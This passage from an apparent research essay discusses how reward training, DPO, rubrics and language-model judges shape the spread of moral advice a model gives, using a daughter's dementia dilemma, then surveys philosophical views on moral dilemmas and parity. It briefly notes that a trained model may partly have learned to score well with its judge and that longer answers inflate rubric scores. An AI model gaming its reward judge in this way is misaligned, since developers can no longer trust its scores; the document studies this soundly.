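where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the tolerance is tighter. Suppose that reward training alone would give A 90 percent, B 6 percent and C 4 percent, and that the target is 50, 30 and 20. With α at 0.5, the result is 75, 15 and 10 percent.

In a related result, β grows without limit while the strength of the pull towards the target stays fixed. Every perspective in the target then keeps some probability, although a low-reward perspective may keep very little. For example, suppose the best answers for A earn 1 point more than the best for B and C, and the pull is as strong as in the experiments. A would end up at about 73 percent, B at 16 and C at 11, whereas under ordinary reward training B and C would fall to zero.

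These results describe an ideal case in which each answer expresses one perspective and the model can set its probabilities freely for every question. The practical version, stance-distribution matching, departs from this ideal. It uses one language model to classify questions as relevant or not to a chosen value, and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing poles. An answer gets extra reward if its stance has been too rare recently and loses reward if its stance has been too common.

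The program pools the stances across all relevant questions, because estimating the shares for each question separately would take many more answers. A model could therefore meet the target by always advising A on 500 versions of the daughter's question, B on 300 and C on 200. Two sisters who described their father the same way would then get the same advice, but that advice might depend on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the question mentions a house or a care home.

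The test was very preliminary. It consisted of two training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, each with 467 questions about cultural values. Each run rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target for another.

| | Attitudes to hierarchy | Individualism |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the target, before | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| KL divergence from the target, after | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded side of the other dimension, first checkpoint | 43% | 82% |
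| Rewarded side of the other dimension, final model | 97% | 91% |

Both runs moved towards their targets while the reward continued to work. On individualism, however, most of the gain came from fewer neutral answers, to which the target gave no weight. The same language model rated stances in both training and the final measurement, so the trained model may partly have learned to score well with that judge. A two-sided scale also suits the daughter's question poorly. C falls in the middle of the inquiry panel's scale from truth to lying, so a target that left out the middle would remove a real option.

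### The pluralistic moral gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of models' answers without any training. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as Scruples, with 51,776 judgements of whether the person's behaviour was acceptable, each with a written reason. They then had a language model rewrite the dilemmas to remove signs of the forum, because models may have memorised the originals or may be biased towards whoever tells the story.

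The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's share. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, as when 70 percent of people but 95 percent of a model's answers call something acceptable. Drawing answers from a group of different models reduced the average gap to 22 points. The models' shares were close to people's when people agreed, and much further off when people were evenly divided.

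The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten values each group mentioned most made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's.

Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, starts by counting how often each value appears in people's reasons. It adjusts these frequencies for the dilemma's topic using a Dirichlet distribution, which lets each topic differ moderately from the overall pattern. For each answer, it then draws a separate profile of a few weighted values and instructs the model to judge the dilemma by them. For the daughter's question, a profile that gives honesty the most weight would probably produce A, while one that favors compassion might produce B or C.

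This reduced the average gap from 22 to 8 points, or 64.3 percent using unrounded figures. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 to 5 points. The profiles contain no verdicts, and a model could have cited different values without changing its verdict, so the smaller gap is good evidence that the values affected the verdicts. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 to 11 points, or 54.2 percent, which is the better guide to new questions.

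The variety of reasons improved less. The ten most common values still made up 51.3 percent of the models' mentions. All the human judgements came from one English-speaking forum, so the results show that models can imitate that community's disagreements, which may differ from those among families and carers.

### Few annotators per question

Plank notes that data with many labels per item can be hard to obtain. Davani and colleagues' hate-speech data had about three annotators per post, and the median Scruples anecdote had eight votes. A sample of eight people has a 17 percent chance of missing C entirely, and a sample of three has a 51 percent chance. Small samples also make it hard to tell a minority view from a mistake. If one person in eight recommends D, that person may have misread the question.

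How serious this is depends on what the developer needs. Training can pool single answers to many similar questions, but checking the result is harder, because an estimate from eight answers would typically miss A's true share by about 18 percentage points, and even one from 100 would miss it by about 5. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested soft labels based on 3 to 100 annotators per item. Its title suggests that the number of annotators needed depends on the measure used.

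This objection is therefore strongest for unusual questions that have few similar questions in the data. A developer could commission a large survey on a few dozen important questions, such as the daughter's, and use it to check a model trained on sparser data. Surveying thousands of questions this way would be expensive.

### The right stance for the wrong reasons

A model can match the shares of A, B and C and still argue badly for all three. It might recommend A because lying is illegal, or B because people with dementia don't deserve the truth. Counting verdicts would reveal neither problem. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore collected verdicts and the moral principles behind them from both people and models, and compared the verdicts separately from the principles.

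Sampling from people's written answers gives the model their reasons, good and bad, along with their verdicts. Dynamic Moral Profiling starts from people's values, but a list of values doesn't include an argument, and the model still has to apply the values sensibly to this father's case.

Stance-distribution matching relies on the reward to distinguish good answers from bad ones within a stance. By the first theorem, the reward still determines which answers advising B are most probable, so a good scoring model would make a careful case for B more probable than a careless one. The target counts both equally. It may not even exclude D, because a scale from truth to lying would put the cruel lie at the same end as the kind one. Only the reward would separate the two lies, so the developer needs a scoring model that can tell good advice from bad within each stance, including stances it would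 not rank first.

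## The case for comparisons and rubrics in place of a reference text

People can often recognise good advice that they couldn't have written themselves. The daughter's brother may not know what she should say, but he can read two drafts and tell which he would rather she followed. A nurse reading the same drafts can point out that one ignores how the father reacts. A developer can train on judgements like these without a reference answer. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones judged better more probable. Checking is usually easier than writing, so, as Snoswell and colleagues argue, a good way of checking moral reasoning could also train models to reason better.

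### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward-based training needs a number for each answer, which preference data don't supply directly. The standard way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, the reward, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 55 percent of people prefer A to B, the gap is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If 90 percent do, it is about 2.20. Developers usually train a second language model, the reward model, to predict the scores from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has compared.

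A gap of 0.20 can arise when everybody slightly favours A and sometimes wavers, or when 55 percent are sure of A and 45 percent are equally sure of B. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, although only the second is a moral disagreement.

### How a narrow majority becomes near-certainty

Training then maximises the same quantity as stance-distribution matching, but without the constraint on shares:

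average reward − (1/β) × KL(model ‖ base model)

A higher β means a weaker KL penalty, although many papers put β in front of the KL term instead, where it has the opposite effect. The best solution is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the base model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution p\*. The objective can be rewritten as (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(model ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the model does best by matching p\* exactly.

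Suppose that the base model gives A and B equal probability and that people prefer A by 55 to 45. The optimum then depends on β as follows:

| β | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% |
| 50 | about 23,000 | over 99.99% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the split, so in this simple case comparisons could serve as a distributional target. But a developer who wants the reward to improve the answers substantially has to weaken the penalty, and the minority's answer then disappears. This happens even when training works as intended, because each B answer lowers the average reward a little, and with a weak penalty nothing makes up for the loss.

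### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rearranges the formula for the optimum so that the reward depends on the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two of them. If w is the answer a person preferred and l the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

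L = −log σ( (1/β) log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − (1/β) log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. Training on this loss is about as simple as SFT.

If many people compare A with B and 55 percent choose A, the loss is lowest at the optimum in the table, for whatever β the developer has set. If only one person judges each pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as cross-entropy does with one fixed reference answer. Unlike SFT, DPO can also reduce its loss while the probabilities of both A and B fall, as long as B's falls faster, because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the comparison, which could include D, the cruel lie.

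### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree for reasons the data don't record, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count if every pair of answers appears equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by adding up the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

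At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for an answer, summed over all opponents, equal that answer's actual wins. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

The Borda count for the daughter's question depends on how people rank all three answers, not only on their first choices. Suppose supporters of A (telling him) prefer C (changing the subject) to B (the kind untruth) because C avoids a lie, and supporters of B prefer C to A because C spares him the news. Suppose also that supporters of C are evenly split between A and B.

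| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 50% | 1.10 |
| **B** | 40% | – | 30% | 0.70 |
| **C** | 50% | 70% | – | 1.20 |

C gets the highest fitted score, about 0.14 above A, although only 20 percent of people put it first. If the base model recommends the three answers at the population's rates of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and β is 50, the trained model recommends C more than 99 percent of the time.

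That may be a sensible compromise, since C is also the answer the fewest people object to. But the result depends on which drafts the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a blunt version of A ("She's dead, Dad") that everyone likes less than A, but that does as well as A against B and C. A gains a full point for beating the blunt version, while C gains only half a point. A then leads C by 2.10 to 1.70, and the model learns to recommend A, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Other rules for combining rankings also have faults.

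Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range would be a sign to the developer that people may disagree about the answer.

### MoReBench

When people choose the better of several answers, they can hardly avoid judging the verdicts. With a rubric, they can instead judge whether an answer deals with the things that matter. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging answers to them. In about 59 percent of the scenarios the model advises a person, as it does with the daughter, and in the rest it has to act, as the father's voice assistant does.

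The criteria came from 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. More than half were from the United States, and most of the others from Britain and Canada. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, a second expert reviewed and could edit them, and the research team checked the result. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Almost 39 percent of the criteria, the largest group, concern whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations. Others cover how clear, logical and practically helpful the reasoning is, and whether the answer avoids harm.

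A short rubric for the daughter's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers that he may grieve afresh each time he hears the news | +3 |
| Weighs honesty against his distress | +2 |
| Considers what he would have wanted when he was well | +2 |
| Suggests words she could use | +1 |
| Recommends something that would frighten or humiliate him | −3 |

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a training reward from MoReBench's rubrics by subtracting the share of the negative weight that an answer incurs from the share of the positive weight that it earns. An answer that argues carefully for A and meets the first four criteria earns 1, and so does an equally careful answer that argues for B. An answer that argues for A but ignores his grief earns 5/8. An answer that recommends D and meets none of the positive criteria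 gets −1. The rubric can therefore separate good advice from bad within each stance, which a list of target shares can't do.

Chiu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics favoured one verdict over another. For each of 30 dilemmas, they had some experts write a high-quality argument for one action and others write one for the opposite action. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. This is good evidence that opposite verdicts can score about equally. But individual rubrics could still favour one side, with their biases cancelling out in the averages.

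If β were 100, a score gap of only 0.02 on one question would turn an even split into 88 to 12. If the scores are exactly equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of A to B, so a rubric that is neutral between verdicts won't correct an imbalance in the base model.

Writing style also affects rubric scores. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and in several model families the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because it spelled out more of its reasoning. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report a length-corrected score. Two Claude models met only 32 and 39 percent of the criteria for practical help, because their reasoning often ended in a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. An answer that sets out A, B and C and then leaves the daughter to decide could lose points for the same reason.

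### Criteria that fit only one line of argument

A narrow criterion, like a reference text, can penalize acceptable answers. An answer that recommends A can meet the criterion "explains that deceiving him would violate his autonomy", but a good case for B can't. Both could meet "considers how each option affects his autonomy". MoReBench instructed the experts to write criteria of the second kind, which reflect what most good answers would include and don't depend on one line of argument.

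Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, concluded that the experts often hadn't followed this instruction. They had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against it and rewrite those that failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. The process altered 44 percent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

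Higher scores don't prove that the original criteria were wrong, since looser criteria are easier to meet. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can organise moral considerations well. The scores could also be close because the new criteria are too general to distinguish a good answer from an adequate one. A rubric's author has to choose between criteria so specific that they exclude sound arguments and criteria so general that almost any answer passes.

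A second comparison doesn't depend on the rewriting. Zhu and Lazar had models write their own rubrics for the same dilemmas and found 5,181 pairs of criteria, one from an expert and one from a model, that covered the same or a closely related point. The same answers met the experts' versions 81.4 percent of the time and the models' versions 89.4 percent of the time. The experts had often put several demands into one criterion, for instance by requiring something to be "suitable and humane".

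The models' rubrics also included most of what the experts' did. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points, although the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72. This suggests that a model can leave considerations out of an answer even when it can identify them. The test may be lenient, though, because a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81 percent. The models also raised points that the experts had missed, which matters because an answer gets no credit for a relevant point that the rubric omits. On deception or manipulation, for example, Zhu and Lazar counted 185 criteria that only the models had and 23 that only the experts had.

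Zhu and Lazar object that nobody can tell whether a model's score is good or bad by human standards, because people didn't do the same task. The closest comparison is Chiu and colleagues' test of neutrality, in which experts' high-quality arguments of around 500 words earned only a little over half of the maximum score. A top score may therefore require more thoroughness than the daughter wants. The two considerations that matter most for her father may help her more than all 20 would.

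### Reward-maximising and distribution-matching training

Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench to test whether moral training needs methods that preserve variety. They compared four methods that maximise reward (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) with FlowRL, which aims to give each answer a probability proportional to e^(βr). This is the KL-penalised optimum without the base model's probabilities. FlowRL matches a distribution of rewards rather than the opinions of a reference population, so answers with equal rewards become equally probable, however many people favour each one.

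Scoring every answer with GPT-5 would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5's judgements. It agreed with GPT-5 87 percent of the time on the main scenarios, but only 69 percent of the time on MoReBench-Theory, a smaller set in which a model has to reason within a given ethical theory. The table shows the average score of a single answer after each kind of training.

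| Method | Main set, Qwen2.5-7B | Main set, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory set, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory set, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO came first every time, and averaging eight answers per question gave similar results. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ in three of the four. The results are therefore stronger evidence for DAPO over the other methods than for maximising reward over matching a distribution, especially as FlowRL was the only distribution-matching method.

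Zhang and colleagues then took 500 high-scoring answers to each question, turned them into vectors that represent meaning, and plotted them in two dimensions. In all six cases they show, solutions to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral questions gathered around one. They conclude that good moral answers are less varied than good mathematical ones, and that alignment doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

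An example from Zhang and colleagues suggests another explanation. A fashion blogger has received a poor dress from a brand that expects a positive review in return for career opportunities. The paper prints six answers, two each from models trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six analyse the situation, list the pros and cons of two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. Rubrics that give points for naming stakeholders, weighing options and offering practical steps would encourage this format. If they do, the single cluster may reflect the style the rubric rewards, and other good answers may be missing because the models didn't write them.

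MoReBench's test of neutrality supports this explanation. When experts argued for opposite actions, both sides scored about equally, so the high-scoring answers to a dilemma can include opposite verdicts. The plot might still not separate those answers, because texts with opposite verdicts can have similar vectors, which is also a problem for Chitale and colleagues' measure of variety. Two solutions to an equation, by contrast, may share little vocabulary.

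A high average score without variety also doesn't show that variety is unnecessary, because the average neither rewards nor penalises variety. If the best cases for A and B both score 1, a model that always recommends A averages 1, and so does a model that recommends each half of the time. Zhang and colleagues do limit part of their claim to "the current reward construction". With that limit, the finding is useful to a developer who wants one thorough, well-organised moral answer, because ordinary reward-maximising methods can produce it.

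### Language models as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges recognise questions on which people disagree. Its No-Consensus benchmark draws on ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers. It includes 143 moral dilemmas, chosen because human annotators were divided over them.

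Five models each answered questions directly and could call a question debatable. In another role, each model compared two short answers, which a copy of itself had written to defend opposite stances, and could declare a tie. On every dataset, all five models were less neutral as judges than when answering. A model that tells the daughter her question is debatable might therefore still consistently prefer A when it scores another model's answers.

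Some of these preferences may be legitimate, since one answer can be better argued than the other. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges responded to the quality of the reasoning. But when two models debated each question in a related test, changing the debaters barely affected how often the judge declared a tie, which suggests that the judge's own leanings mattered more than the debaters did. When the judge models scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, some became more neutral on moral dilemmas and others became less neutral. All five judge models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

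The amplification is worse when the judge favors one answer more strongly than people do. If people prefer A to B by 55 to 45 but the judge picks A nine times in ten, the reward gap grows from 0.20 to 2.20. Even with β at 2, a model that initially recommends A and B equally often will end up recommending A about 99 percent of the time.

Judges that can declare ties need a slightly different formula. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, use one in which

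P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j))

Here s is an answer's score, and ν is greater than 1. The remaining probability goes to a tie. If ν is 2 and the scores are equal, each answer wins a third of the time, and they tie a third of the time. If ν is 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The study tested whether rewarding a model for good arguments would also improve its moral judgements. It used 156 dilemmas extracted from four classic works of literature. In each, a character has two duties and, according to a logic program, can't fulfil both. A model with about 4 billion effective parameters argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and care ethics. It wrote eight answers each time, then compared every pair of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

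Before training, the model judged arguments reasonably well. When it chose the same human-written argument in both orders, it agreed with human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. After training, its answers used "must" and "should" much more often, whichever ethical perspective it was arguing from. The table compares the model before and after training, using dilemmas and advice questions it hadn't trained on.

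| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. In nearly half of the conflicts, it still sided with whoever narrated, even when the same conflict was retold from the other side. It might firmly recommend B when the daughter wrote that she couldn't bear to hurt her father, and A just as firmly when her brother wrote that he hated deceiving him. A developer who tested only whether the order of the options changed the verdict would not detect this bias.

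The experiment used one small model and trained it once in each setup, so larger models or a separate judge might do better. Two variants of the training, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, also improved consistency without reducing the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

### Judging the reasons

The case for tests like these is part of a broader argument that developers should look at how a model reaches a verdict as well as the verdict. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised A as the reference answer could perform well on the daughter's question without being competent, and its advice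 might stay the same when the facts changed.

One way to test this is to change one detail of a question at a time. Haas and colleagues recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant details, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed a co-author of the *Nature* paper. A competent adviser might change its answer if the father stopped grieving at the news, but not if he asked on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Haas and colleagues also recommend using new questions that can't have appeared in the training data, and asking the same question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers when only the format changed.

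Snoswell and colleagues found that most research still concentrates on verdicts. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference standard, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Twenty-seven papers examined the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict.

They propose four requirements in place of a correct answer. A model should give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. In their view, people who disagree about morality can still cooperate with someone who meets these requirements, because they can predict how that person will respond to reasons.

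Sometimes the best response to a moral question is to ask for more information. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise earlier evaluations for not properly testing whether models notice that they need it, and Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that did test this. A single reference answer that recommends A, B or C trains the model not to ask the daughter how her father reacts, whereas a rubric can give points for asking.

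An answer can give good reasons and still reach a bad verdict. It could mention the father's grief, his past wishes and the value of honesty, and then recommend something that doesn't follow from any of them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that MoReBench's rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning before it. Criteria with negative weights can rule out some bad verdicts, such as D, but only those that the rubric's author anticipated.

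Scoring only the reasoning is not enough for the father's voice assistant. A rubric can score the reasoning the assistant writes before it speaks, and Chiu and colleagues scored models' reasoning this way. But the father hears only the reply, so somebody still has to decide which replies are acceptable.

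## Whether more than one moral answer can be correct

Whoever decides which replies the father's voice assistant may give needs some idea of what makes a reply acceptable. Two people can agree that A, B and C are all acceptable and mean quite different things, because the statement can express at least five philosophical claims. These claims support different training targets.

| Claim | What it implies for the daughter |
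|---|---|
| One answer is right, but nobody knows which | Two of A, B and C are mistakes |
| Several acts are permissible | She may choose any of the three |
| The options are on a par | None is best, but they aren't equally good either |
| Every option leaves a wrong behind | Whatever she does, she fails in a duty to her father |
| Correctness depends on a standpoint | A can be correct by one community's standards and B by another's |

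None of these claims makes D, the cruel lie, acceptable, except perhaps the last, if some community's standards allowed it.

### One right answer that nobody has identified

A moral realist can believe that exactly one of the three answers is right and that people disagree only because the question is hard. Similarly, doctors who disagree about a diagnosis don't conclude that the patient has several diseases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses the term "epistemic conflict" for cases where one duty takes priority but the person can't tell which.

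Its best-known example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Some philosophers think the student was only unsure of the consequences. In their view, he should have gone if he had known that he would make a difference to the war, and stayed if he had known that he wouldn't. Much of the daughter's uncertainty is also about consequences. If she knew that her father's grief would ease with repetition, as it did for Hughes's patient, the case for A would be much stronger.

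If only one answer is right, a developer should care how likely each answer is to be right, which may differ from how popular it is. Suppose that after studying the evidence, a developer gives A a 40 percent chance of being right, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. A model that always gives A has a 40 percent chance of being right. A model that gives the answers in those proportions has a chance of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 35 percent. Matching the probabilities can never do better than always giving the most probable answer, because it sometimes gives a less probable one. Uncertainty about which answer is right is therefore a poor reason for a distributional target.

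The most probable answer isn't always the best choice. Suppose that A and B each do 10 units of moral harm if they are wrong, while C does only 2. The expected harm is 0.60 × 10 = 6 for A, 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 for B and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for C. The developer should then choose C, even though it is the least likely to be right. The harm numbers are hard to set because doing so requires measuring a needless lie and a needless shock on the same scale, and people who disagree about honesty will also disagree about that scale.

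Both calculations produce a single verdict, but the surrounding text can still include the doubt. For example, the answer to the daughter could be that changing the subject is probably safest, but that some people do better with the truth.

### Several permissible acts

Morality may rule out some acts and leave the choice among the rest to the person acting. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say both choices are wrong. Her duty is to save one or the other. Someone who can afford a meaningful gift to only one charity may choose among several good ones. A moral theory that allows this still gives complete guidance, because it classifies every option as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

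On this view, the full moral truth about the daughter's question is that she may do A, B or C but not D. A reference answer that recommends A is consistent with that truth, and becomes false only if it adds that telling him is the one decent thing to do, or that B would be wrong. The question "May she say 'at the shops'?" also has a single correct answer, yes, no matter how many people would choose something else.

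Of the five claims, this one is the most compatible with a single reference answer, since any choice among permissible acts is harmless in itself. It is also compatible with the other targets if they exclude D. Rahman and Pokharel's loss fits it almost exactly, because it rewards the total probability of the valid answers and ignores how the model divides it. Preference data fit less well, because an annotator asked whether A or B is better must rank two acts when neither is morally better, so the ranking may reflect taste or writing style.

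But the claim that all three acts are permissible needs defending, and a strict opponent of lying would reject it for B. The comparison with the drowning swimmers is also imperfect. The two swimmers have the same claim to rescue, which explains why the rescuer may save either. A and B serve different values, so it is less obvious why neither is better.

### Options on a par

Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine goods such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no single scale measures them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* treats this pluralism as the most obvious reason to think that some options can't be ranked, but adds that pluralism alone doesn't prove it. One option can be clearly better than another even when they serve different values. If B spared the father a moment's sadness but destroyed all his trust in his daughter, B would plainly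 be worse, even though honesty and comfort are different values.

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses the small-improvement argument to defend a more precise claim. One example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie based only on which tastes better to you now.

1. Neither the pie nor the sorbet tastes better to you.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better to you than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream does not taste better to you than the sorbet.
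4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. Steps 2 and 3 together rule that out, so they aren't equally tasty.
5. The pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, rather than concluding that the two desserts can't be compared. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. They are usually very different in kind and roughly as good as each other overall. For example, two essays can both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is solid but repeats the lectures.

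The argument applies to the daughter's choice. Suppose that A+, telling her father gently with the wedding album open in front of them, is better than A. Someone who thinks neither A nor B is better may well think that telling the truth with the album isn't better than the kind untruth either. If so, A and B can't be equally good.

Some philosophers reply that one option is better and we just can't tell which. Chang chose desserts to block this reply, because a person can hardly be ignorant of what tastes better to them. If the whipped cream makes too small a difference to notice, one can add more. Chang then argues that if options can be on a par when ignorance isn't the problem, they can be on a par in other hard choices too. That step is less secure in the daughter's case, because she has no special authority over what is best for her father and may not know how he will react. Parity is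 a plausible account of her choice only if she would still find neither option better once she knew his reaction.

Others think that the relation between the options is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may similarly be indeterminate whether A is better than B. The philosopher John Broome's technical argument for this view depends on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples. A simpler argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that everyone already accepts that vagueness exists, so if it explains the hard cases, there is no need for a fourth relation. Chang objects that if the ranking were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which doesn't seem true of hard choices.

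This disagreement affects the training target. Chang considers a coin toss reasonable between equally good options but irrational between options on a par, and a model with a distributional target does something close to tossing a weighted coin for each user. Chang would have the daughter commit to one option by putting herself behind something it offers, such as honesty with her father, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Drifting into whichever option is easiest would also be rational, but it would express less of who she is. Nobody can make the commitment for her, which is a reason to prefer a multi-view answer when options are on a par. A model that simply tells her to choose A gives her acceptable advice but makes her more likely to drift.

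Parity helps explain why people's answers vary. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. People who prefer different answers could then have the same facts and make no mistake. This justifies describing them all as reasonable, but not choosing between their answers at random.

Choosing at random is a problem here because the father asks every day. Philosophers have long worried that a series of choices, each justified, could leave someone worse off. A person who kept switching between music and law might have good reasons for each switch and still end up with a poor career. If the daughter picked her answer at random each morning, her father might hear on Monday that his wife had died and on Tuesday that she was at the shops. He could neither grow used to the loss nor have the comfort of not knowing.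 Always giving A and always giving B could be on a par, while a daily mixture of them was worse than either.

Preference scores also have trouble representing parity. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one number, so one of any two answers must score higher or they must be equal. If an annotator who finds neither A nor B better picks each half the time, A and B get equal scores. A+ scores higher than A, so it also scores higher than B, and training will favour it over B. But according to the third step of the small-improvement argument, A+ is not better than B. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option an interval of values doesn't solve the problem either. The ranges of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose might therefore help a developer notice such a case without representing it correctly.

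### Every option leaves a wrong behind

The daughter may feel that she fails her father whatever she does, and in a genuine moral dilemma she would be right. In such a dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The best-known defenders of the view that such dilemmas exist are Bernard Williams, in a 1965 essay, and Ruth Barcan Marcus, in a 1980 paper.

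Their opponents argue that dilemmas lead to a contradiction:

1. She ought to do X.
2. She ought to do Y.
3. She can't do both.
4. From 1 and 2, she ought to do both X and Y.
5. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so from 3, it is not the case that she ought to do both.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Opponents conclude that one of the first two steps must be false. Williams instead rejects the move to step 4, called agglomeration, because a person in such a conflict thinks that she ought to do each of the two things, not that she ought to do both.

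Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's description of the conflict but thinks that rejecting agglomeration goes too far. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten, she ought to meet both, but that doesn't follow without agglomeration. Beirlaen instead combines two duties only when the person can fulfil both, which avoids the contradiction and keeps the ordinary inference in cases like Mary's.

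Marcus denies that a conflict between duties shows any fault in the rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains, she counts a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances, even if actual circumstances make that impossible. Even a single rule can produce a conflict when someone owes the same thing to two people and can give it to only one. The unmet duty remains, so guilt is appropriate, and it motivates people to arrange their lives so that fewer such conflicts arise.

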